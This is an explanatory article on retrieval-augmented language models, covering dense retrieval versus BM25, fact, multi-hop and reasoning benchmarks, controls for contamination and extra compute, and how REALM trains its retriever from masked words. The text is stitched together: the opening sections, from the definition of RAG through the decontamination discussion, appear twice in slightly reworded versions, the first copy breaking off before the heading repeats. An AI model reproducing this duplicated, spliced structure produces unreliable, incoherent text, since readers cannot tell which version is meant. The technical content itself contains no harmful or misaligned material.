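# Retrieval-augmented language models, and whether external context improves reasoning

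## What is a retrieval-augmented language model, and what would show that it reasons better?

A retrieval-augmented language model looks up text in an outside collection and uses what it finds when it answers. The technique is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Researchers developed it to get better answers to factual questions, and it is more contested whether it also helps a model solve mathematics problems or write programs. In *A Survey of RAG-Reasoning Systems in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take the common view that retrieval makes models more factual but falls short on problems that need several steps of inference. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 dispute the claim that it falls short on these problems.

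### Facts in the weights

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train it by hiding part of a text, having the network predict the hidden part, and adjusting the weights to make the right prediction more likely. Some models learn to fill in blanks, while the ones behind today's chatbots learn to predict the next word and write by doing this repeatedly.

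Guessing a missing word well takes facts as well as grammar. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom", which BERT, a Google model from 2018, correctly completes with "pound". BERT picked up this fact through a great many small adjustments during training, and no engineer can point to where it is stored. Knowledge held this way is called parametric memory, and a model that answers from it alone is answering closed-book.

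Facts stored in a model's weights are hard to update. When a country elects a new president, the old name stays in the weights until someone trains the model further. The facts are also hard to trace, because the model gives no source, and it can produce a false statement (a "hallucination") as fluently as a true one. And they take many weights to store. Guu and colleagues compare several sizes of Google's T5 model on real search queries. The closed-book score rose from 27.0% with 223 million weights to 34.5% with 11.3 billion, about fifty times as many.

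Retrieval keeps facts in ordinary text outside the network, where people can read and edit them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, which introduced the RAG model, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) tested how far this solves the updating problem. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the same model, without retraining it, who held each one, first with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and then with a 2018 copy. The model got 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders right with the copy from the matching year, but 12% and 4% with the other copy.

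### One question, from start to finish

The easiest way to see the parts of such a system is to follow a question through it. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) uses the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?"

The system needs a datastore, the collection of text that it will search. Karpukhin and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into about 21 million passages of 100 words, the units that the system stores and fetches. When the question arrives, the retriever scores the passages against it and returns the best few. Karpukhin and colleagues tested with 20 or 100, while recent work often uses only three. Ideally, one of them mentions that the actor Sala Baker played the villain Sauron. The generator, a language model, then takes the question and the passages and produces "Sauron". Karpukhin and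 colleagues call the generator the reader, and theirs could only copy a string of words out of a passage. The 2020 RAG model and its successors write the answer freely. Some systems also use a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the retriever's list, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models*. One-shot retrieval means searching once and then answering.

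The retriever here uses dense retrieval. One neural network turns each passage into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, ahead of time. Another turns the question into a vector of the same length. A passage's score is the inner product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results.

Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of 768, and the question becomes (2, 1). The Sauron passage is (3, 1), a passage on filming in New Zealand is (1, 3), and one on the pound sterling is (0, 1). Their scores are 2×3 + 1×1 = 7, 2×1 + 1×3 = 5, and 2×0 + 1×1 = 1, so the Sauron passage ranks first. Training adjusts the vectors to raise each question's score with a passage that answers it and lower its score with passages that do not. A passage can score highly without sharing any words with the question.

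BM25, the standard formula from before neural search, works entirely on words in common. In the form that *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) uses, the score of a passage *p* for a query *q* is

$$\text{BM25}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,p)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,p)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|p|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words *t* of the query. IDF(*t*) is a weight that is large for rare words, *f*(*t*, *p*) counts how often the word occurs in the passage, and the last fraction compares the passage's length with the average. The constant *k*₁ controls how quickly repeated occurrences stop adding to the score, and *b* controls how much the score drops for long passages. With Karpukhin and colleagues' setting of *k*₁ = 0.9, a word in a passage of average length contributes its weight if it occurs once, 1.31 times its weight if it occurs twice,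 and 1.74 times its weight if it occurs ten times.

For the Tolkien question, BM25 gives a passage no credit for containing "villain", because the question says "bad guy". Dense retrieval can match the two. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues found a passage containing the answer among the top 20 for 78.4% of questions with dense retrieval and 59.1% with BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 did better, with 68.8% against 63.2%. They suspect that this is partly because the people who wrote SQuAD's questions were looking at the passage and so reused its words. The way questions are collected can determine which method looks better, and this applies to every benchmark below.

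### Three kinds of task

Most confusion about retrieval and reasoning comes from running together tasks that make quite different demands.

A fact question asks for something that one passage states outright. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues) collects queries that several people had typed into Google, with answers that annotators marked on Wikipedia pages. For example, the answer to "what color was john wilkes booth's hair" is "jet-black". *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) similarly collects 95,000 questions from trivia and quiz-league websites, such as which politician won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009.

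The usual score for such questions is exact match, the percentage of the system's answers that are identical to a reference answer for the question. It is easy to compute but strict: if the only reference answer for Booth's hair is "jet-black", then "black" scores zero. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that real queries often have several acceptable answers, so exact match tends to understate how many of the system's answers a person would accept.

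A multi-hop question needs facts from two or more passages. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The system must first establish that this is Thom Yorke, then find his birthday. The dataset has about 113,000 questions, which crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia paragraphs. In one of its two test settings, the system receives the two paragraphs it needs, shuffled among eight others found by a word-matching search. These eight are distractors, passages that look relevant but do not help. In the other setting, the system has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 92% of the questions in their development set need more than one hop. Answering them takes some reasoning, but mostly to get the lookups in the right order.

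In a reasoning-intensive problem, the facts alone do not give the answer. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from the 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Two finite sets of integers are "cousins" if they are the same size, share no element, and can be paired off, one number from each set, so that the numbers in each pair differ by 1. If a set has exactly 4040 cousins, what is the fewest elements it can have? Solving this depends on noticing, rather than looking up, that such a set breaks into separate runs of numbers spaced two apart, and that a run of *k* numbers multiplies the count of cousins by *k* + 1. Since 4040 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 101, the smallest possible size is 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 100 = 107.

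These are the benchmarks that papers on retrieval and reasoning use most:

- **MATH** collects competition mathematics problems. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, test on it, and many others use a 500-problem subset, MATH-500.
- **AIME** is harder and has only 30 problems a year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) notes, so exact match is fair.
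- **GPQA** has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote to be difficult for non-experts even with free use of the web. GPQA-Diamond is the 198 of these that most expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong.
- **LiveCodeBench** sets programming problems. The scorer runs the program and checks whether it works.
- **MMLU** covers 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level, in multiple-choice form. According to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), students collected the questions by hand from free sources online.
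- **MMLU-Pro** is a harder successor with about 12,000 questions and up to ten options in place of four, which cuts the value of guessing.

The last two are hard to classify as tests of either facts or reasoning. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) call the original MMLU mostly knowledge-driven, and they have decent evidence for this. Asking a model to write out its steps before answering lowered scores on MMLU, but on MMLU-Pro it raised the score of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, by 19%. Although they designed MMLU-Pro to test reasoning, they attributed only 39% of 120 GPT-4o errors on it to flawed reasoning, with 35% due to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to calculation mistakes. A textbook page might fix the errors caused by missing knowledge, so a retrieval system could score much higher on MMLU-Pro without reasoning any better.

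### Four ways to get a better score

Suppose a model fails the cousins problem closed-book, and then solves it with three retrieved passages in its prompt. The scores above depend only on the final answer or the finished program, not on the working, so they don't show why the model succeeded the second time. Four explanations are possible, and a control that addresses one may not address the others.

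The passages may have supplied a missing fact, such as a definition or a formula. Retrieval is meant to do this, and the benefit is real, but fact questions already measure it. One control is to sort the questions by whether any retrieved passage contains the needed fact, and check whether the gain remains where none does. Lewis and colleagues sorted Natural Questions this way and found that the 2020 RAG model still got 11.8% right when no retrieved passage contained the answer. The model must have drawn on its weights for those answers, perhaps with a hint from the passages. A closed-book run on the same questions is needed to tell how many of those answers retrieval contributed to.

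Or the passages may have supplied a method. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, distinguish factual knowledge (definitions, formulas, theorems) from procedural knowledge (how to reframe a problem, which approach to choose, when to check or backtrack). A passage explaining that independent runs multiply the count would be procedural knowledge for the cousins problem. It would supply much of the hard part without containing 107. To isolate the effect of the method, an experimenter can hold the stored problems fixed and vary what the datastore keeps about each one. Arabzadeh and colleagues compare storing a model's full working with storing only its final output. If the full working helps more, the extra help comes from the method, since the related problems are the same.

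The third possibility is that the passages contained the test question and its answer. Benchmarks circulate online, and MMLU itself came from the web. The standard precaution is decontamination, or deleting text that resembles the test questions. Lyu and colleagues list every run of 13 consecutive words in each paragraph and each question, divide the number of runs the two share by the number of distinct runs across both, and delete the paragraph if the result is over 70%. This catches copies that stand alone but misses reworded ones, and by my arithmetic it can also miss an exact copy inside a longer paragraph.

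## What is a retrieval-augmented language model, and what would show that it reasons better?

A retrieval-augmented language model looks up text in an outside collection and uses what it finds when it answers. Researchers developed this technique, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), to get better answers to factual questions. Whether it also helps a model solve mathematics problems or write programs is more contested. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of RAG-Reasoning Systems in Large Language Models*, take the common view that retrieval makes models more factual but falls short on problems that need several steps of inference. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 dispute that it falls short on such problems.

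### Facts in the weights

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train it by hiding part of a text, having the network predict the hidden part, and adjusting the weights to make the correct prediction more likely. Some models learn to fill in blanks, while the ones behind today's chatbots learn to predict the next word and generate text by doing this repeatedly.

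Guessing a missing word well takes facts as well as grammar. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom", which BERT, a Google model from 2018, correctly completes with "pound". BERT acquired this fact through many small adjustments to its parameters during training, and engineers can't easily locate where it is stored. Researchers call knowledge held this way parametric memory, and a model that relies on it alone is answering closed-book.

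Storing facts in a model's weights causes three problems. The facts are hard to update, because when a country elects a new president, the old name stays in the weights until someone trains the model further. They are hard to trace, because the weights contain no source that a reader could check, and the model can produce a false statement (a "hallucination") as fluently as a true one. And storing more facts can take many more weights. Guu and colleagues compare several sizes of T5, another Google model, on real search queries, where going from 223 million weights to 11.3 billion, about fifty times as many, raised the closed-book score from 27.0% to 34.5%.

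Retrieval keeps facts in ordinary text outside the network, where people can read and edit them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the RAG model, tested how well replacing that text updates the model's answers. The researchers listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They then asked the same model who held each one, using a Wikipedia copy from each date, without retraining it. With the copy that matched the year, it got 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders right. With the other year's copy, it got 12% and 4%.

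### One question, from start to finish

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) uses the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" Following this question through the system shows what each part does.

The system needs a datastore, the collection of text that it will search. Karpukhin and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into about 21 million passages of 100 words, the units that their system stores and fetches. When a question arrives, the retriever scores the passages against it and returns the best few. Karpukhin and colleagues used 20 or 100 in their tests, while recent work often uses only three. If the search succeeds, one of them mentions that the actor Sala Baker played the villain Sauron. The generator, a language model, then takes in the question and the passages together and produces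 "Sauron". Karpukhin and colleagues call this part the reader, and theirs could only copy a string of words out of a passage. The 2020 RAG model and its successors can write answers that don't appear word for word in a passage. Some systems also use a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the retriever's first list, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models*. One search followed by one answer is called one-shot retrieval.

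The retriever here uses dense retrieval. Ahead of time, one neural network turns each passage into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Another network turns the question into a vector of the same length. A passage's score is the inner product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding up the results.

Suppose the vectors had two numbers instead of 768, and the question became (2, 1). The Sauron passage, (3, 1), would score 2×3 + 1×1 = 7. A passage on filming in New Zealand, (1, 3), would score 2×1 + 1×3 = 5, and one on the pound sterling, (0, 1), would score 2×0 + 1×1 = 1, so the Sauron passage comes first. Training raises the score of each question with a passage that answers it and lowers its score with passages that do not. The calculation doesn't require the question and the passage to have a word in common.

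BM25, a standard formula from before neural search, works entirely on words in common. In the form that *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) uses, the score of a passage *p* for a query *q* is

$$\text{BM25}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,p)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,p)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|p|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words *t* of the query. IDF(*t*) is a weight that is large for rare words, *f*(*t*, *p*) counts how often the word occurs in the passage, and the last fraction compares the passage's length with the average. The constant *k*₁ controls how quickly the gain from repeating a word shrinks, and *b* controls how much long passages are penalized. With Karpukhin and colleagues' setting of *k*₁ = 0.9, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length contributes its weight, a word that occurs twice contributes 1.31 times its weight,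 and a word that occurs ten times contributes 1.74 times its weight.

For the Tolkien question, BM25 doesn't count "villain" as a match because the question uses "bad guy", but dense retrieval can match the two. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues found that dense retrieval returned a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, BM25 did better, with 68.8% compared with 63.2% for dense retrieval. They suspect that this is partly because SQuAD's annotators wrote each question after seeing the passage and so reused its words, which would favor BM25.

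### Three kinds of task

A fact question asks for something that one passage states outright. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built *Natural Questions* from queries that several people had typed into Google, and had annotators mark the answers on Wikipedia pages. One query is "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", and the answer is "jet-black". Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* from about 95,000 questions on trivia and quiz-league websites, such as which politician won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009, and then looked for supporting documents.

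The usual score for such questions is exact match. A program gives the system's answer one point if it matches any reference answer on a list and zero otherwise, then reports the percentage of answers that matched. This is easy to compute but strict, so if the list for Booth's hair contains only "jet-black", the answer "black" earns nothing. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that real queries often have several acceptable answers, so an exact-match score can understate how many of the system's answers a person would accept.

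A multi-hop question needs facts from two or more passages. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", which requires a system to identify Thom Yorke and then find his birthday. The dataset has about 113,000 questions, written by crowd workers who had been shown paragraphs from Wikipedia. In one of its two test settings, the system receives the two paragraphs it needs mixed with eight distractors, which are passages that look relevant but do not help, found by a word-matching search. In the other, it has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 92% of their development questions need more than one hop. Answering these questions takes reasoning, but much of it consists of doing the lookups in the right order.

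In a reasoning-intensive problem, the facts alone do not give the answer. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from the 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Two finite sets of integers are "cousins" if they are the same size, share no element, and pair off so that the numbers in each pair differ by 1. What is the smallest possible size of a set with exactly 4040 cousins? The solver doesn't need to look up any facts, but has to see that such a set breaks into separate runs of numbers spaced two apart, and that a run of *k* numbers multiplies the count of cousins by *k* + 1. Since 4040 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 101, the smallest size is 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 100 = 107.

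Papers on retrieval and reasoning mostly use these benchmarks:

- MATH collects competition mathematics problems. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, test on it, and others use a 500-problem subset, MATH-500.
- AIME has only 30 problems a year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) notes, so exact match is fair.
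- GPQA has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote to be difficult for non-experts even with free use of the web. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 that most expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong.
- LiveCodeBench sets programming problems. The scorer runs the program and checks whether it works.
- MMLU covers 57 subjects, at levels from elementary to professional, in multiple-choice form. According to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), students collected the questions by hand from free sources online.
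- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with about 12,000 questions and up to ten options in place of four, which cuts the value of guessing.

MMLU and MMLU-Pro test a mix of factual knowledge and reasoning. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, call the original MMLU mostly knowledge-driven and give decent evidence for this. Asking a model to write out its steps before answering tended to lower scores on MMLU, but it raised the MMLU-Pro score of GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, by 19%. Yet MMLU-Pro, though designed to test reasoning, also depends on knowledge. When they reviewed 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on it, they attributed 39% to flawed reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. Retrieved text might fix the errors caused by missing knowledge, so a retrieval system could score much higher on MMLU-Pro without reasoning any better.

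### Four ways to get a better score

A model might fail the cousins problem closed-book, then solve it with three retrieved passages in its prompt. The benchmark scores only the final answer, so the score does not show why the model succeeded the second time. There are four possible explanations, and a control for one may not address the others.

The passages may have supplied a missing fact, such as a definition or a formula. That is a real benefit, but fact questions already measure it. One control is to sort the questions by whether any retrieved passage contains the needed fact, and check whether the gain remains when none does. Lewis and colleagues sorted Natural Questions in roughly this way and found that the 2020 RAG model still got 11.8% right when no retrieved passage contained the answer. The model must have drawn on its weights for those answers, perhaps with hints from the passages.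 Only a closed-book run on the same questions would show how many of them retrieval helped with.

The passages may instead have supplied a method. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, distinguish factual knowledge (definitions, formulas, theorems) from procedural knowledge (how to reframe a problem, which approach to choose, when to check or backtrack). A passage explaining that separate runs multiply the count would be procedural knowledge for the cousins problem. It would not contain 107, but it would still solve much of the hard part of the problem. To isolate the effect of procedural knowledge, an experimenter can hold the stored problems fixed and vary what the datastore keeps about each one. Arabzadeh and colleagues compare storing a model's full working with storing only its final output. If the full working helps more, the extra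 help cannot come merely from exposure to related problems.

Another possibility is that the passages contained the test question and its answer. Benchmarks circulate online, and MMLU's questions came from the web. The standard precaution is decontamination, which means deleting text that resembles the test questions. Lyu and colleagues compare every paragraph with every question by their runs of 13 consecutive words. They divide the number of runs the two share by the number of distinct runs in either, and delete the paragraph if the result is over 70%. This catches copies that stand alone, but it misses reworded copies and some verbatim copies inside longer paragraphs. For example, a 60-word question has 48 such runs. If a 200-word solution follows it in the same paragraph, the overlap is 48 runs out of 248, or 19%, so the paragraph stays in.

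Dates are a more reliable control. Arabzadeh and colleagues test on AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, which were published after the problem collections used in their datastore. When Wu and colleagues use Google, they accept only pages from before the end of 2023. This cutoff excludes pages with AIME 2024 or 2025 problems but not pages with MATH problems, because MATH dates from 2021.

A model reasons better if it gets through steps that it used to get wrong, although the passages contained neither the fact, nor the recipe, nor the answer. No control detects this directly, so researchers have to rule out other explanations, including two more. One is that any extra text in the prompt might change the score. Arabzadeh and colleagues check this with randomly chosen passages, which left two of their three models' AIME scores unchanged and lowered the third's by five points. The other is extra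 computation. Wu and colleagues' system makes several attempts at each problem and keeps the most promising, which helps with or without retrieval. With its larger budget, it beat the plain model by 19.5% on average, but it beat a version with the same number of attempts and no retrieval by only 8.9%, so roughly half of the gain did not come from the datastore.

Whether using a supplied method counts as reasoning is partly a matter of definition. A student who looks up a technique and applies it to an unfamiliar problem is reasoning, and it seems fair to give a model some credit for doing the same. But the gain may disappear when the datastore lacks the right technique, and this is hard to test. Arabzadeh and colleagues concede that their own test is weak. Their stored solutions are mostly mathematics, and many of the same habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking the result,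 also help with the science and programming problems they try next.

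## How does REALM learn to retrieve without being told which documents are right?

The dense retriever in the Tolkien example had to train on questions paired with passages that answer them. Somebody has to mark those passages or write a program that guesses them, and both are hard at scale. Guu and colleagues, at Google, trained REALM's retriever on ordinary text instead. They hid words in a sentence, had the retriever fetch passages, and measured how much each passage helped the model predict the hidden words. Training then raised the retriever's scores for passages that helped more than average and lowered its scores for the rest. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) places REALM among the first systems to build retrieval into pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from general text before engineers fine-tune it, or train it further for a particular task.

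### Filling a blank in two steps

In a blog post about REALM, Guu and colleagues give the example "We paid twenty __ at the Buckingham Palace gift shop." To fill in "pounds" without retrieving a document, a model must have stored which country the palace is in and what currency that country uses, and connect the two. A passage that names the United Kingdom's currency makes this much easier.

Call the sentence with the blank *x*, the hidden word *y*, and a passage *z*. REALM calculates the probability of the right word as

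$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z} p(y\mid z,x)\;p(z\mid x)$$

Here *p*(*z*|*x*) is the probability that the retriever assigns to passage *z*, and *p*(*y*|*z*,*x*) is the probability that the encoder assigns to the right word given that passage. The sum averages the encoder's probabilities over passages, weighted by the retriever's probabilities. Computing it doesn't require knowing which passage is right, so the method works without labels.

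The retriever is the inner-product kind from the Tolkien example, with one network for the sentence and another for the passage, and *f*(*x*,*z*) is its score for the pair. To turn scores into probabilities, REALM uses the standard formula, called a softmax:

$$p(z\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x,z)}}{\sum_{z'}e^{f(x,z')}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values add up to 1. A passage that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable.

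The encoder, a third network, reads the sentence and the passage joined as one sequence, so it can relate any word of one to any word of the other. The retriever cannot, because it compresses the whole passage into one vector before it receives the sentence. The encoder is slower, though, because it has to run again for every combination of sentence and passage, while passage vectors can be reused. All three networks are copies of the smaller version of BERT, with about 110 million weights each, giving REALM a total of 330 million.

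### Searching 13 million passages during training

For the datastore, Guu and colleagues split the December 2018 English Wikipedia into just over 13 million passages. The sum above has a term for each passage, and running the encoder 13 million times for one blank is impractical, so REALM sums over only the eight most probable passages. This loses little if nearly all passages have a probability close to zero, as one would expect with a retriever that works.

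REALM still has to find those eight passages. Ranking passages by probability gives the same order as ranking them by inner product, and fast algorithms can approximately find the largest inner products without calculating them all. These algorithms need an index, a searchable structure built in advance from the passage vectors.

Every training step changes the network that produces the passage vectors, so the 13 million stored vectors are slightly wrong after one step. Recalculating them all after each step would take far too long. REALM instead runs two jobs side by side. One trains the model, while the other takes a snapshot of the current weights, recalculates every passage vector, and builds a new index for the first job to use. This takes about 500 training steps, and then the second job starts again with a new snapshot.

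The stale index does limited damage because REALM uses it only to choose the eight candidates. The training job then recalculates those candidates' vectors with the current weights and uses the new vectors to compute the probabilities. An old index can therefore cause REALM to miss a good passage, but it cannot distort the scores of the passages it finds. Pre-training ran for 200,000 steps of 512 sentences each, so the index went through roughly 400 versions.

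### Which passages go up and which go down

Training adjusts the weights to raise the logarithm of *p*(*y*|*x*). Guu and colleagues work out what this does to the retriever:

$$\nabla \log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z} r(z)\,\nabla f(x,z),\qquad r(z)=\left[\frac{p(y\mid z,x)}{p(y\mid x)}-1\right]p(z\mid x)$$

The symbol ∇ means the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. The number *r*(*z*) sets how strongly a training step pushes the score of passage *z*, upward if *r*(*z*) is positive and downward if it is negative.

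Suppose, with invented numbers, that the datastore holds only three passages for the Buckingham Palace sentence. The retriever gives probability 0.5 to a passage on the opening hours of museum shops, 0.3 to one on British currency, and 0.2 to one on the changing of the guard, which hints at London. The model predicts "pounds" with probability 0.1 given the first passage, 0.9 given the second, and 0.2 given the third. The overall probability of "pounds" is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36.

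| Passage | Retriever's probability | Probability of "pounds" after reading it | Calculation of *r* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop opening hours | 0.5 | 0.1 | (0.1/0.36 − 1) × 0.5 | −0.36 |
| British currency | 0.3 | 0.9 | (0.9/0.36 − 1) × 0.3 | +0.45 |
| Changing of the guard | 0.2 | 0.2 | (0.2/0.36 − 1) × 0.2 | −0.09 |

Only the currency passage gains, because it is the only one that lifts the encoder above its average of 0.36. The guard passage is twice as helpful as the one on opening hours but still loses, since 0.2 is below 0.36. The opening-hours passage loses most because it is the least helpful and the retriever favored it. The three numbers add up to zero, so a passage can only gain if others lose.

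If a step changed the three scores by exactly these amounts, the retriever's probabilities would move from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.35, 0.47 and 0.18, and the probability of "pounds" would rise from 0.36 to 0.49. Real steps don't change the scores this neatly, because they change weights that all passages share.

By Bayes' rule, *r*(*z*) is also the change in a passage's probability once the hidden word is known. The retriever gives the currency passage a probability of 0.30 without seeing the word. Once the word is known to be "pounds", the probability that this passage was behind it is 0.3 × 0.9 / 0.36 = 0.75, and the difference is the 0.45 in the table. Each training step therefore moves the retriever's probabilities toward those given the word, so the hidden word takes the place of labels. Guu and colleagues also work out the extreme case, in which one passage makes the right word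 certain and every other passage makes it impossible. The gradient is then identical to that of ordinary supervised training with that passage marked as correct.

The formula also has weaknesses. Because it multiplies everything by *p*(*z*|*x*), a helpful passage's score barely changes if the retriever ranks it very low, and doesn't change at all if the passage is outside the top eight. If the encoder predicts the word equally well whichever passage it reads, the bracket is zero for all of them and the retriever stops learning. Finally, the formula raises a passage's score whenever the passage makes the right word more probable, whether or not it supports the answer.

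### Four additions, and the failure that each prevents

The formula alone was not enough. Guu and colleagues describe four additional measures, and the **warm start** is the one that addresses the weak points above. An untrained retriever returns passages unrelated to the sentence. The encoder then learns to ignore them, so its predictions no longer vary with the passage and the retriever gets no signal to learn from. To avoid this, they start the encoder from BERT's weights and first train the retriever on the inverse cloze task, which is simpler.

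Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) introduced that task in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, for an earlier system called ORQA. A cloze test asks for the words missing from a text, while the inverse gives a sentence and asks which passage it came from. In their example, the sentence describes animals that are slower than horses but have the stamina to outrun predators, and the retriever has to pick out the passage on how zebras walk, gallop and zigzag, though the sentence never uses the word "zebra". Matching words is still useful in search, so Lee and colleagues left the sentence inside its passage 10% of the time. ORQA's final question-answering score fell by almost 10 points when they always removed the sentence, and by 6 points, to about the level of BM25, when they never removed it.

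After this exercise, ORQA trained directly on real questions with known answers, and counted a retrieved passage as right if it contained the answer. This signal is noisy. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about how many congressional districts Alabama has, where a passage about Alabama being one of seven states with a certain food tax also contains "seven". The signal was still usable after the warm start. Lee and colleagues had to discard fewer than 10% of the questions because no retrieved passage contained the answer, and would have expected to discard almost all of them with a random start. ORQA never changed its passage vectors after the warm start, but REALM adds a stage of training on hidden words that does change them.

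REALM **masks only names and dates**, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969", to avoid blanks that can be filled without looking anything up. For example, anyone can complete "I am so thirsty. I need to __ water", so no passage is better than any other and the retriever learns nothing useful from it. A small tagging model finds the names, and a pattern finds the dates.

Some names are still easy to guess from the sentence or from what the encoder has stored in its weights, so REALM includes an empty passage, the **null document**, among the eight candidates. When the encoder predicts well without help, training favors retrieving the empty passage over an irrelevant one. Guu and colleagues also use the empty passage as a baseline, defining a passage's utility as the log-probability of the right word with that passage minus the log-probability with the empty one. Average utility rose steadily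 over pre-training and predicted the later question-answering score better than REALM's overall success at filling blanks did.

When the training sentences and the datastore both come from Wikipedia, REALM **excludes the source passage** of each sentence from the retrieval candidates. That passage contains the hidden word, so it would receive a very large positive weight, and the retriever would end up searching for identical strings. Later experimenters remove benchmark questions from their datastores for much the same reason.

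### What the tests showed in 2020

For question answering, the question replaces the sentence and the answer replaces the hidden word. The encoder reads the top five passages and selects a run of words from one of them. Fine-tuning uses question-answer pairs, but nobody marks which passages are right.

REALM correctly answered 40.4% of the test questions in Natural Questions. The closed-book T5 with 11 billion weights, over 30 times as many as REALM, got 34.5%, and ORQA got 33.3%. REALM also beat ORQA on two smaller sets of real search queries, by 4 points on WebQuestions and 13 on CuratedTrec. These were the best published scores at the time, though Karpukhin and colleagues reached 41.5% on Natural Questions the same year.

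REALM made twice as many passes over the Natural Questions training data as the original ORQA. In the ICML version of the paper, Guu and colleagues gave ORQA the same longer fine-tuning, and it reached 34.8%. Against this fairer baseline, the gain from REALM's pre-training is 5.6 points on this benchmark, not 7.1.

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) report a score of 32.6% for T5 in their own table. The score rose to 34.8% after they gave T5 extra training on filling in hidden names and dates, as REALM does. So some of what Guu and colleagues found about masking also helps a model that doesn't retrieve. Roberts and colleagues also checked 150 T5 answers that had been marked wrong and found that only 62% were really wrong. In one case, T5 gave an actress's full name where the reference answer had her stage name. They expect this problem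 to affect T5 more than a system that copies from passages, so exact match probably exaggerates REALM's lead over T5.

Guu and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of REALM to see which mattered. The table gives two scores on the Natural Questions development set: the final percentage of correct answers, and how often the answer appeared in the top five passages before any fine-tuning on questions.

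| Version | Correct answers | Answer in top five before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Full REALM | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| Only the retriever from REALM pre-training | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| Only the encoder from REALM pre-training | 35.3 | 13.9 |
| Neither (ORQA) | 31.3 | 13.9 |
| Random words hidden | 32.3 | 24.2 |
| Random runs of words hidden | 35.3 | 26.1 |
| Index rebuilt 30 times less often | 28.7 | 15.1 |

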